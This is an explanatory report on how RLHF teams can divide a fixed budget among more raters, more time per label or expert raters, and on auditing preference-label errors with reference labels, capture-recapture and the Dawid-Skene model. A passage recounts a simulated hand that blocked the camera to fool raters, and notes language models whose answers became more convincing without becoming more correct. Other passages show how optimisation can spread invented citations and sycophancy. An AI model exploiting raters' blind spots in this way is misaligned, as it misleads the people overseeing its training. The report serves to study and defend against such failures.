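# Spending a fixed feedback budget on rater time, rater count or rater skill

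## What a feedback budget buys and how labels go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers. A developer shows a person two answers to the same question, asks which is better, and repeats this many thousands of times. The developer then uses the choices to train the model further. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, and most large language models have since been trained with some form of it.

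A team with a fixed budget for judgements must decide how many people look at each comparison, how long they spend on it, and how much they know about the subject. These decisions affect how many labels are wrong and which mistakes reach the model unnoticed.

### From a comparison to a trained model

A rater is a person paid to judge model answers. Expert raters, unlike general raters, have special knowledge of the subject. The unit of work is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two model answers. The rater picks the better answer, and that pick is the label. When several raters judge the same pair, the team usually merges their picks into one label, most simply by majority vote.

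Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model until it can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. Last, they train the language model to write answers that score well.

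The link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for contests between two sides. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data set as probable as possible under this formula. If raters choose A over B nine times in ten, the reward model should end up scoring A about 2.2 points higher.

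In the last step, the main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the main model close to its starting point. Raters never read most of these answers, so what the main model learns to write depends on what the reward model learned from a limited set of labels.

Preference training is now one part of a longer process. Lambert describes it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks that a program can check, for example by running code or comparing a sum with the known answer. Raters matter most for advice, explanations, summaries and other long answers that no program can mark.

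### The budget and its three choices

A feedback budget obeys a simple identity:

cost = pairs × raters per pair × hours per label × hourly wage + recruiting, training and checking

Suppose a team has $100,000 and sets aside $20,000 for recruiting, training and checking. A general rater who earns $25 an hour and spends five minutes on each pair costs $2.08 per pair, so the remaining $80,000 pays for 38,400 pairs with one label each. For better labels, the team can spend more on each pair and cover fewer pairs, and three ways of doing this cost the same.

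| Purchase | Raters per pair | Minutes each | Hourly wage | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More raters | 5 general | 5 | $25 | $10.42 |
| More time | 1 general | 25 | $25 | $10.42 |
| More skill | 1 expert | 5 | $125 | $10.42 |

At that price, the $80,000 covers 7,680 pairs, a fifth as many as before. The row with the fewest wrong labels depends on the kind of mistake the raters make.

The rows differ in how raters spend the paid minutes. Reading two 400-word answers takes about three minutes and twenty seconds at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. Five raters with five minutes each therefore spend two thirds of their time reading the same text, and each has less than two minutes left to look anything up. A single rater with 25 minutes reads the answers once and has more than twenty minutes for checking. The expert has no more time than the general raters but may recognise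 a false claim without looking it up.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, class the trade-off between cost and quality as fundamental, meaning that running RLHF better would not remove it. They also note that many raters earn a fixed sum per example, which rewards cutting corners. In terms of the identity, a piece rate fixes the product of hours and wage, so raters earn more per hour by spending less time on each example. A team that wants 25 minutes of attention therefore has to pay for the time, or at least measure it.

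### What raters earn

Published pay rates make both $25 and $125 realistic. The Nation (2025) reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies raters to Google, started general raters at $16 an hour and paid "super raters", most of whom hold a master's degree or a doctorate, $20 or more. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), relaying a WIRED investigation, gave $28 to $32 an hour for super raters on GlobalLogic's own payroll and $18 to $22 for those doing the same work through subcontractors. Rates also fall. According to Futurism's *Short Changed*, Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to train AI models, closed a data-labelling project for Meta that paid $21 an hour and offered the workers a very similar one at $16.

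Experts cost more, and their rates vary widely. In January 2026, Mercor's job postings ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and the company put its average at $86 (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'*). By October, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys (PYMNTS, 2026, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*). Across the whole market, the median was $50 an hour on December 5, 2026, with a typical range of $35 to $150, based on 3,262 advertised rates on the AITraining.jobs job board (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*).

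In *The AI Training Rate Card*, AITraining.jobs also compares hiring platforms' median advertised rates within each field. The gap between the lowest and highest medians is wide in every field.

| Field | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 | 4.9 |
| Law | $20 | $141 | 7.1 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 | 10.0 |
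| Software and IT | $30 | $110 | 3.7 |

Part of this spread arises because platforms hire in different countries, but a gap remains among jobs open to US residents. For those jobs in law, medicine and finance combined, one platform advertised a median of $300 and another $24. The wage is thus a poor guide to skill. A team that moves from $25 to $125 an hour needs to test the raters on pairs with known answers to find out whether the more expensive ones make fewer errors. It should also use the billed rate in the identity, because a company that supplies raters adds its own margin to their pay.

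The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. That was about twice the daily total Angelo had reported seven months earlier.

There is less evidence on minutes per label. *GlobalLogic cuts over 200 AI raters on Google projects*, a Particle News digest of other outlets' reporting, says workers described timers of about five minutes per task. *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, a digest from Briefly, describes one worker who did dozens of tasks a day at roughly ten minutes each. Not all of these tasks were comparisons of two answers, so five minutes per preference label is plausible but not an established norm.

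### Random, shared and undetected errors

To judge a label wrong, a team needs a standard to compare it with. This is usually a reference label, made with much more care, time or knowledge than an ordinary label and treated as correct. Some pairs have no such standard. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too wordy. Neither user is mistaken. The errors discussed here occur in pairs where one answer is better, on grounds that a careful judge could establish.

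Suppose a user asks whether a common painkiller is safe to take with a blood pressure drug. Answer A is correct, a little dull, and advises the user to ask a pharmacist. Answer B is fluent and well organised, says the combination is safe, and cites a clinical trial, with journal and year, that does not exist. Five general raters each spend five minutes on the pair, and all prefer B. A sixth person spends half an hour on it, searches for the trial, finds nothing, reads up on the two drugs and picks A.

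The invented citation is a hidden flaw, a defect that a reader can easily miss. The five raters made a **shared error**, a wrong label that most raters of the same kind would give to the same pair. Another five general raters would very probably pick B as well. A **random error** is a wrong label that other raters of the same pair would be no more likely than usual to repeat, such as a misclick or a lapse in concentration. If one of the five had meant to choose the better answer but clicked the wrong button, the other four would probably have outvoted the mistake.

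An **undetected error** is a wrong label that the team's routine checks do not reveal. The most common check is agreement between raters, and all five raters agreed on the wrong label for this pair. Their errors were not independent, because they all read the same persuasive text and none of them had time to look up the source. If each rater had independently been wrong on 20% of pairs, all five would have been wrong together on only one pair in 3,125, and their agreement would have been strong evidence that the label was right.

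Whether raters share an error is a separate question from whether the team's checks will detect it. A misclick goes undetected if only one rater labels the pair, because there is no second label to compare it with. A shared error is detected if the team has a reference label for that pair. But when agreement between raters is the only check, adding raters exposes random errors and leaves most shared errors undetected.

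*Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among the common faults of preference data and suggests fact-checking, expert labels and grounding answers in retrieved documents as remedies. Fact-checking requires more rater time, and expert labels require more skill. Casper and colleagues note that raters may also share other influences, such as popular misconceptions and instructions that nudge everyone towards evasive answers. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions could tilt many raters' choices the same way, a hypothesis they have not yet tested. Their reasoning makes clear that an error can survive averaging even if raters don't influence one another, as long as each leans in the same direction.

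### Why a shared error does more harm than its frequency suggests

Random labeling errors mostly shrink the score gaps that the reward model learns. Suppose careful raters would choose the better of two answers 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. If random slips flip 20% of the labels, the labels still favor the better answer 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The gap shrinks to about 1.05 but still favors the better answer, and collecting more labels makes the estimate of this smaller gap more precise.

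Experiments partly confirm that reward models tolerate random label errors, although the errors do the most harm on hard questions. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of a reward model's training labels with arbitrary ones, then tested the model on RewardBench, a standard set of pairs with known better answers. The model scored 0.804 with 25% of the labels corrupted, close to its result on clean data, and 0.757 with 50% corrupted, where guessing would score 0.5. Some arbitrary labels are right by luck, so the share of wrong labels was lower than those percentages. Between the two noise levels, the score on reasoning fell from 0.722 to 0.619, while the score on safety hardly changed. Real mistakes are less evenly spread than this artificial noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement.

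When most raters make the same error, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher. If raters pick the answer with the invented citation nine times in ten, the model learns a gap of 2.2 in favour of that answer, and more labels from the same kind of rater only make that estimate more precise. Testing the reward model on labels held back from training does not reveal the problem, because those labels contain the same error and a model that favours invented citations scores higher on them.

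The last training step then multiplies the damage. Suppose a model invents a citation in 2% of its answers, so that about 4% of its preference pairs contain exactly one such answer. If raters get nine in ten of those pairs wrong and everything else right, only 3.5% of all labels are wrong, which most teams would call a good result. The main model then trains against the scores. In theory, the best model under the usual penalty for drifting multiplies the odds of the favoured kind of answer by exp(gap/β), where gap is the difference in score between the two kinds of answer and β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 1, the odds rise ninefold and invented citations go from 2% of answers to 16%. With β = 0.5, the odds rise 81-fold and the share reaches 62%. Real training does not hit this optimum exactly, and a real reward model weighs many other features of an answer, but a weaker penalty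 still lets a rare error spread further.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) mathematically analyses another error that raters share, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. On this analysis, the bias comes from the labels rather than from optimisation. The learned reward picks it up from the labels, and it can then grow as training optimises more strongly for that reward.

Raters are not the only source of error. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated surface features such as length and compared the choices of preference models, which can serve as reward models, with those of people. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. They relied on these features more than people do, so even perfect labels on the existing pairs might not fix the problem. The paper tried adding pairs in which the answer with the surface feature loses.

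Casper and colleagues describe a case from before the chatbot era in which a system learned to exploit a blind spot that all its raters shared. Researchers wanted a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, and raters judged its attempts from two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it, and the raters could not tell the difference. Language models can fail in the same way, and researchers have since trained some whose answers became more convincing to raters without becoming more correct.

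## Measuring errors that agreement between raters does not reveal

One person with a side view of the simulated hand would have corrected the raters' mistake. Finding errors that raters share in preference labels likewise requires judgements based on better information than ordinary labels are. A team first decides what counts as an error. It then makes reference labels for a random sample of pairs, compares them with the ordinary labels, and uses the mismatches to estimate how many errors its routine checks missed.

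### Errors and legitimate disagreement

Raters often disagree without anyone being wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two collections of preference pairs, mostly from real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The researchers called a pair divergent if raters disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs where every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divergent. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who thought it significantly better.

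The researchers then read samples of the divergent pairs and sorted them by cause. One pair can have several causes, so the shares overlap. The main ones were these:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
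| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The last row covers false claims and broken output that some raters missed or took less seriously than others. Multiplying the row's values by the share of divergent pairs gives between 5% and 6% of all pairs in both collections (0.14 × 39% and 0.24 × 24%). These figures are rough, because the researchers built their categories on only 100 pairs from each collection, and three of them agreed only moderately when they sorted another 50 from each. The figures also leave out every pair on which the raters agreed, so they cannot include a case like the painkiller question.

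What counts as an error also depends on why the team uses raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to assess, and then a label is wrong if the designers would overrule it. They may supply evidence about a fact, and then a label is wrong if it supports a false conclusion. Or they may represent a population and have some authority over how the system behaves. A rater in this third role who prefers the shorter answer has made no mistake, even if every designer prefers the longer one. Errors can still occur, for example when a rater misclicks or when the panel does not resemble the population.

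Coyne considers agreement between raters a sensible check when the raters extend the designers' judgement or report on facts, but not when they represent a population, because people with different views should disagree. Coyne advises splitting the judgement into parts and choosing a role for the raters in each. For the painkiller pair, a team could ask which answer is more accurate and, separately, which one reads better. The team could then use a reference label to check only the judgements of accuracy.

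Some disagreement comes from the task. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed 10 researchers about labelling projects. They use the word "error" only when a rater does not follow the instructions. They also identify problems caused by vague instructions, material that lacks the necessary information, judgements that depend on personal values, and the wrong kind of rater, such as an AI model labelling pairs meant to capture human preferences. Retraining raters does not fix vague instructions. They cite managers who rejected many raters' work and refused to pay for it because agreement was low, although unclear tasks were the more likely cause.

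Clearer instructions can help a great deal. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had people and AI models repeat text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies. When they clarified an underspecified set of instructions, the people agreed more with each other and with the models. A team that clarifies its instructions before an audit avoids paying experts to discover that they were unclear.

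*VariErr NLI* (2024) offers a way to separate errors from real differences of opinion item by item. Raters decided whether one sentence follows from another and wrote a reason for each label. In a second round, they judged whether their own and their colleagues' reasons made sense. A label counted as an error if the rater who gave it no longer accepted the reason. The two rounds took each rater about 41 hours for 500 items, or five minutes an item.

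It is simpler to give raters the same pair twice, some weeks apart. A rater who reverses the choice may have guessed, lost concentration or never had a firm preference. Few researchers run this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that did, out of more than 80,000 in a large archive of language research. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that each rater gave on similar prompts in PRISM, a collection of people's scores for AI answers. The median rater gave scores at least 15 points apart in more than half of these comparisons. The prompts were similar but not identical, so some of the differences may have been reasonable.

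Neither method exposes a shared error, because a rater who believed in the invented trial will probably accept the same reason and make the same choice a month later. The audit therefore needs a rule for what counts as an error. A workable rule is that a label is wrong only if the auditor can give a reason, based on the written instructions, why the other answer is better. Auditors also need a third option for pairs with no defensible winner, because otherwise differences of taste are counted as errors.

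### Why agreement does not prove correctness

How often two raters agree depends on how often each is wrong and on whether they are wrong about the same pairs. Suppose each rater independently has a 5.5% chance of mislabeling any given pair. Alternatively, suppose 10% of pairs contain a hidden flaw, and each rater independently mislabels 90% of those pairs and 5% of the rest. The raters agree on about 90% of pairs in both cases.

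| | Errors spread evenly | Errors concentrated on hidden flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which two raters agree | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong labels among the agreed pairs | 0.3% | 9.3% |

A team that measures only agreement cannot tell which column describes its data, although the second has nearly thirty times as many wrong labels among the agreed pairs. (The effective number of raters, which a later section explains, puts a figure on this dependence.)

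Four of the ten academics and industry researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed in late 2025 acknowledged that high agreement between raters does not imply high correctness. Nine of the ten had managed labelling projects, and most of these managers still tried to reach high agreement, partly because they expected outsiders to distrust labels without it. One spoke of "a gap between what is publishable" and what researchers ought to be doing. Seven described calculating agreement, four compared labels with reference labels, and eight read through some of the labels to see whether they passed the "sniff test". The sample is small, and managers at commercial labelling companies may work differently.

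Trying to raise agreement can make labels less accurate. One interviewee's team was marking gender stereotypes in trial transcripts and could not agree whether to count an interrupted exchange once or three times. The team chose longer units of text to raise agreement. As a result, a remark that a lawyer repeated three times counted only once, although repetition makes it more powerful.

Agreement is still informative when raters have the evidence in front of them. In *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), two people independently classified 64 citations, many of which the researchers had deliberately distorted. A machine-learning expert then checked the labels the two agreed on and found almost all correct. However, the sample was small. Even if all 64 citations had been labelled correctly, the true error rate could have been almost 5%.

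*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, had less reassuring results. It compared the choices of three AI judges with those of four people on 100 pairs. Where the people reached a consensus, it matched the AI judges' choice on 24 of 31 pairs (77.4%) when the AI judges were unanimous and on 11 of 19 (57.9%) when they split two to one. Unanimous labels were probably better on average, but the people still rejected seven of the 31.

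### Making reference labels

The most direct way to make a reference label is to give a small panel of experts search tools, a way to run code, and as much time as they need. Each expert should first work alone, without seeing the ordinary label, and write down a reason before discussing any disagreement with the others. This is expensive, and seven of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed said that limits on money and time kept them from using experts regularly.

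Experts without tools can miss the same flaws as everyone else. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had people relabel pairs from a verified reference set. People without AI help matched the reference labels less often than people with it, especially on objective questions. Even the assisted labels matched only 87% of the time on objective questions and 77% on subjective ones. This kind of comparison also tends to favour the method most similar to the one that produced the reference labels.

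AI assistance introduces its own errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of other models' answers in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). The model found more bugs than paid human reviewers but also invented more. The researchers warned that such critics could introduce new, consistent biases into labels. If a team's raters and auditors use the same AI assistant, both groups may accept the same false claim.

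A second opinion from an ordinary rater is cheaper than an expert panel but much weaker. McAleese and colleagues took answers from ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called "flawless". Reviewers who read a critique of an answer marked it down substantially in 24% of cases, while second raters working without help gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of answers. But the reviewers saw only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. If the critic reported problems in a quarter of all answers, the reviewers would have marked down 6% of the total, the same share as the unaided raters; if it reported problems in every answer, they would have marked down 24%. The two percentages therefore suggest that unaided raters miss flaws, but don't establish how many.

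A team that plants flaws in answers does not need an expert verdict on them, because it already knows what is wrong. Someone takes a sound answer, replaces a real source with an invented one or adds a bug to the code, and records the change. The team then slips these answers into the normal work and counts how many of the flaws the raters catch.

Even skilled reviewers can miss many errors. In one experiment, researchers added nine major errors to each of three reports of clinical trials and gave them to medical journal reviewers. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that reviewers found 2.6 on average, and *Keep calm and carry on* gives averages of 2.58 to 3.0 for the three reports, each read by more than 400 reviewers. The reviewers missed about two thirds or more of the errors. In McAleese and colleagues' study, the human reviewers had a median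 of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer, but they caught substantially fewer planted bugs than the AI critics. The researchers attributed this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

Planted flaws may differ from natural ones. McAleese and colleagues asked people to insert bugs that an AI critic would sometimes miss. The resulting bugs were harder to find and, on average, more severe than natural bugs that raters had already reported. But those natural bugs were also a biased sample, since somebody had noticed each of them. Nobody has a list of the natural flaws that everyone missed, so the detection rate for planted flaws is only a guide to how often raters would catch them. A team can make it a better guide by modelling planted flaws on those that earlier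 audits uncovered, matching their subject and subtlety.

Tasks with checkable answers provide the cheapest reference labels. When only one of two answers to a sum is right, or only one of two programs passes a set of tests, the team can check thousands of ordinary labels against such results at almost no cost. The answer key can still be wrong. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found many errors and ambiguous items in two data sets that translate English sentences into formal logic. A program can also pass its tests and still contain a security hole. The larger limitation is that no program can check most of the answers for which a team needs raters. Raters who judge arithmetic well may not notice an invented clinical trial.

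These methods work best together. Expert panels can judge natural pairs, planted flaws can test both the panels and the raters, and checkable tasks can reveal careless work cheaply. But if all the reference raters share the ordinary raters' mistake, the audit will confirm the wrong label.

### Auditing a random sample

To audit the labels, the team draws pairs at random, obtains reference labels for them, and divides the number of wrong ordinary labels by the number of pairs checked. Random selection matters because the error rate among suspicious labels is not representative of the whole collection. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used a statistical score to pick out 450 suspicious pairs from the 8,552 test pairs in HH-RLHF, a public collection of preference data. An AI model judged 191 of the 450 labels (42%) to be wrong, but that rate cannot be applied to the whole collection.

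For a true error rate p, the number of audits needed to estimate it to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is approximately

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

With an expected error rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, the required sample size is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0004, or about 456 audits. Halving the margin quadruples the number of audits needed.

| Expected error rate | Within 3 points | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
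|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 203 | 456 | 1,825 |
| 10% | 384 | 864 | 3,457 |
| 20% | 683 | 1,537 | 6,147 |

The size of the full data set hardly matters unless the team audits a large part of it. Each audit takes half an hour of expert time at $125 an hour, so 456 audits cost $28,500. A later section works out what share of the budget to spend on them.

To estimate undetected errors, the team should audit a sample of the labels that passed its routine checks. Suppose three raters judge each of 10,000 pairs and agree unanimously on 7,000. An audit of 456 unanimous pairs finds 23 wrong labels, or 5%. The best estimate is 350 undetected errors among the 7,000, with a plausible range of about 210 to 490. The 3,000 split pairs need a separate sample, because the team already knows they are doubtful and can send them for further review.

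A low overall error rate can hide a high rate in one subject. If a fifth of the pairs concern medicine, an overall rate of 5% could mean 21% in medicine and 1% elsewhere. A random sample of 456 pairs would include only about 91 medical ones, enough to estimate their error rate to within about 8 points. A team that worries about medical answers should audit more of them, then weight each subject's results by its true share of the data when calculating the overall rate.

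When audits find no errors, the formula above does not work, but dividing 3 by the number of audits gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the error rate. If 300 audits find no errors, the limit is about 1%, because a true error rate of 1% would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). If 30 audits find no errors, the limit is about 10%.

These calculations treat the reference labels as correct. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a mismatch may mean that the ordinary label is wrong, that the reference is wrong, or that both readings are defensible. *M4FC* (2025) measured the effect of mistaken checkers on a fact-checking data set. Pairs of paid checkers reviewed its labels, and the researchers later verified the entire test set themselves, finding only 0.7% of the labels wrong. Counting a label as wrong whenever either checker objected would have greatly overstated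 the error rate, because checkers often objected to correct labels.

Auditors also differ in strictness. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* had AI models from three companies check its pairs. At least two of the three agreed that the label was wrong in 118 cases, and all three agreed in 38. The count of errors varied fivefold, from 191 to 38, depending on the standard of proof.

If the team knows how its auditors err, it can correct the estimate. Let e be the true error rate, d the share of wrong labels that auditors catch, and f the share of correct labels that they mistakenly reject. The audit will then report

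measured rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

and rearranging gives

e = (measured rate − f) / (d − f)

Suppose auditors catch 80% of wrong labels (d) and reject 3% of correct ones (f). A true error rate of 5% then appears as 6.85%, and the correction recovers the 5%. Planted flaws can be used to estimate d, and pairs with well-established labels to estimate f. The result depends heavily on the estimate of d. If the auditors catch only 40% of natural errors, the same measured rate of 6.85% corresponds to a true rate of 10.4%. If they cannot recognise a certain kind of flaw at all, even 300 clean audits put no limit on how common it is.

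### Estimating how many flaws nobody found

Capture-recapture can estimate roughly how many errors the auditors themselves missed. Ecologists developed the method to count animals. They mark the animals they catch on a first visit, return later, and check what share of the second catch is already marked. Software engineers adopted it in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

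Suppose two reviewers independently search the same set of answers for flaws. Reviewer A finds 30, reviewer B finds 24, and 12 flaws appear on both lists. A found half of the flaws on B's list (12 of 24). If B's list is a fair sample of all the flaws, A found about half of those too, so the total is about 60:

total = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Together the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different flaws, which leaves 18 unfound. With small counts, many researchers prefer Chapman's version of the formula, which adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 at the end: 31 × 25 / 13 − 1 ≈ 58.6 flaws in total, or about 17 unfound. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) applies this version to links between mathematical statements.

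A single answer rarely contains enough flaws for this calculation. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that a team can instead add up the counts over many items and estimate a common defect rate. The result is the number of flaws, not the number of wrong labels. These differ because a label is still correct when raters miss a flaw in an answer they rejected anyway.

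The method assumes that B is no more likely to find a flaw that A found than one that A missed. This is usually false, because some flaws are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. The reviewers' lists then overlap more than they would by chance, and because the formula divides by the overlap, the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 60 flaws, but A and B have similar habits and both find the same 18 flaws instead of 12. The formula gives 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together the reviewers have found 36 different flaws, so only 4 seem to remain, when there are 24.

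The estimate also leaves out flaws that neither reviewer can see. Suppose the answers contain 60 flaws that reviewers can find and 40 invented citations that neither reviewer looks up. The counts of 30, 24 and 12 stay the same, and so does the estimate of 60, but the true total is 100, so 58 flaws remain unfound instead of 18.

Evidence from other fields is consistent with this reasoning. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* tested the method on real software inspections and found that it tended to underestimate the number of defects, especially with fewer than four inspectors. A review of French health records, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, describes a similar dependence between lists of patients. The hospital doctors who record a diagnosis often also report the case to other registers, so the lists overlap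 more than independent ones would. The review recommends at least three sources because two lists alone are not enough to measure their dependence.

False alarms have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. If four of B's 24 reported flaws are not real, the estimate should be 30 × 20 / 12 = 50, not 60. The estimate is also too high when two reviewers describe the same flaw in different words and the team fails to match the descriptions. Someone therefore has to verify the reported flaws and compare the lists before calculating the estimate.

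If a team verifies the flaws and matches them carefully, it can treat the result as a probable minimum. It can reduce dependence between reviewers by giving them different methods, for example by asking one to look up every source and another, who knows the subject, to check the reasoning. With a third reviewer, the team can test whether any two find the same flaws more often than independent reviewers would, although the total will still omit any flaw that none of the three can see.

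## Combining several raters' labels: majority vote and the Dawid-Skene model

Majority vote, the simplest way to combine several raters' labels, counts every rater equally. The Dawid-Skene model estimates from the labels themselves how often each rater is wrong, and gives reliable raters more weight. Both methods reduce random errors, but neither reliably corrects a mistake that most raters share.

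### What extra raters buy when errors are independent

Suppose an odd number n of raters judge a pair, each is right with probability p, and a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. The majority is right if more than half of the raters are right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

Here k is the number of raters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. If three raters are each right 75% of the time, all three are right on 42.2% of pairs (0.75³) and exactly two are right on another 42.2% (3 × 0.75² × 0.25). The majority is therefore right on 84.4%. With five such raters, the majority is right on 89.6%.

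| Accuracy of each rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 7 raters | 9 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% | 73.3% |
| 75% | 84.4% | 89.6% | 92.9% | 95.1% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

When each rater is right 75% of the time, every two raters added to a majority vote remove roughly a third of the remaining errors. Adding weaker raters helps much less. A majority vote of nine raters who are each right 60% of the time is still less accurate than one rater who is right 75% of the time. If raters are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the majority vote less accurate.

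Adding a second rater does not improve accuracy. Two independent raters who are each right on 75% of pairs are both right on 56.25% and disagree on 37.5%. Settling the disagreements by coin toss brings accuracy back to 75%. The second label only helps identify doubtful pairs, which is useful if someone then reviews them.

The formula overestimates the accuracy of a majority vote when some pairs are harder than others. Suppose raters are right 95% of the time on half of the pairs and 55% of the time on the other half, for an average of 75%. A majority vote of three raters is then right on 99.3% of the easy pairs and 57.5% of the hard ones, or 78.4% overall, compared with the 84.4% the formula gives. Voting helps less here because the easy pairs had few errors to remove and the individual votes on the hard pairs are close to chance.

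### The Dawid-Skene model

Clinicians make mistakes when they record a patient's condition, and often nobody knows the true condition to check them against. To address this problem, Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced a model that estimates the clinicians' error rates and the patients' true conditions together.

*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes and reanalyses the original data. Five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale, working from a standard form for each patient. One of them rated every form three times, several weeks apart.

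The model describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label for each true answer. A rater of preference pairs who leans towards whichever answer appears first might have this one:

| Truly better answer | Rater picks the first | Rater picks the second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 5% |
| Second | 35% | 65% |

If the first and second answers are each better half the time, this rater is right 80% of the time. But a pick for the second answer is much stronger evidence than a pick for the first. The rater picks the second answer 65% of the time when it is better and 5% of the time when it is worse, a ratio of 13. For the first answer, the rates are 95% and 35%, a ratio of only 2.7. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference. To use the difference, the team has to record which answer each rater saw first.

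Pullin and colleagues give a real example in which five dentists looked for tooth decay on X-rays. Four were highly accurate on healthy teeth but less accurate on decayed ones. The fifth was much better at recognising decayed teeth than healthy ones.

**The likelihood.** Let π(t) be the share of pairs whose true label is t, and let c_j(t, y) be the probability that rater j gives label y when the true label is t. If raters err independently once the true label is fixed, the probability of the votes on pair i is

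P(votes on pair i) = Σ_t π(t) × Π_j c_j(t, y_ij)

where y_ij is rater j's label for that pair. The sum runs over the possible true labels, and the product runs over the raters who judged the pair. Multiplying these probabilities over all pairs gives the likelihood of the whole data set. The best estimates of π and c are the values that make this likelihood as large as possible.

**The algorithm.** If the team knew the true labels, it could find each rater's error rates by counting. If it knew the error rates, it could work out the probable true labels. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between the two. With q_i(t) as the current probability that pair i has true label t, it works as follows:

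1. Take the majority vote on each pair as a first guess at the true label.
2. Estimate the error rates from the current guesses (the M-step). c_j(t, y) is the sum of q_i(t) over the pairs that rater j labelled y, divided by the sum of q_i(t) over all the pairs that rater j labelled. π(t) is the average of q_i(t) over all pairs.
3. Update the guesses from the error rates with Bayes' theorem (the E-step). q_i(t) is π(t) × Π_j c_j(t, y_ij), divided by the sum of the same expression over all possible true labels.
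4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers barely change.

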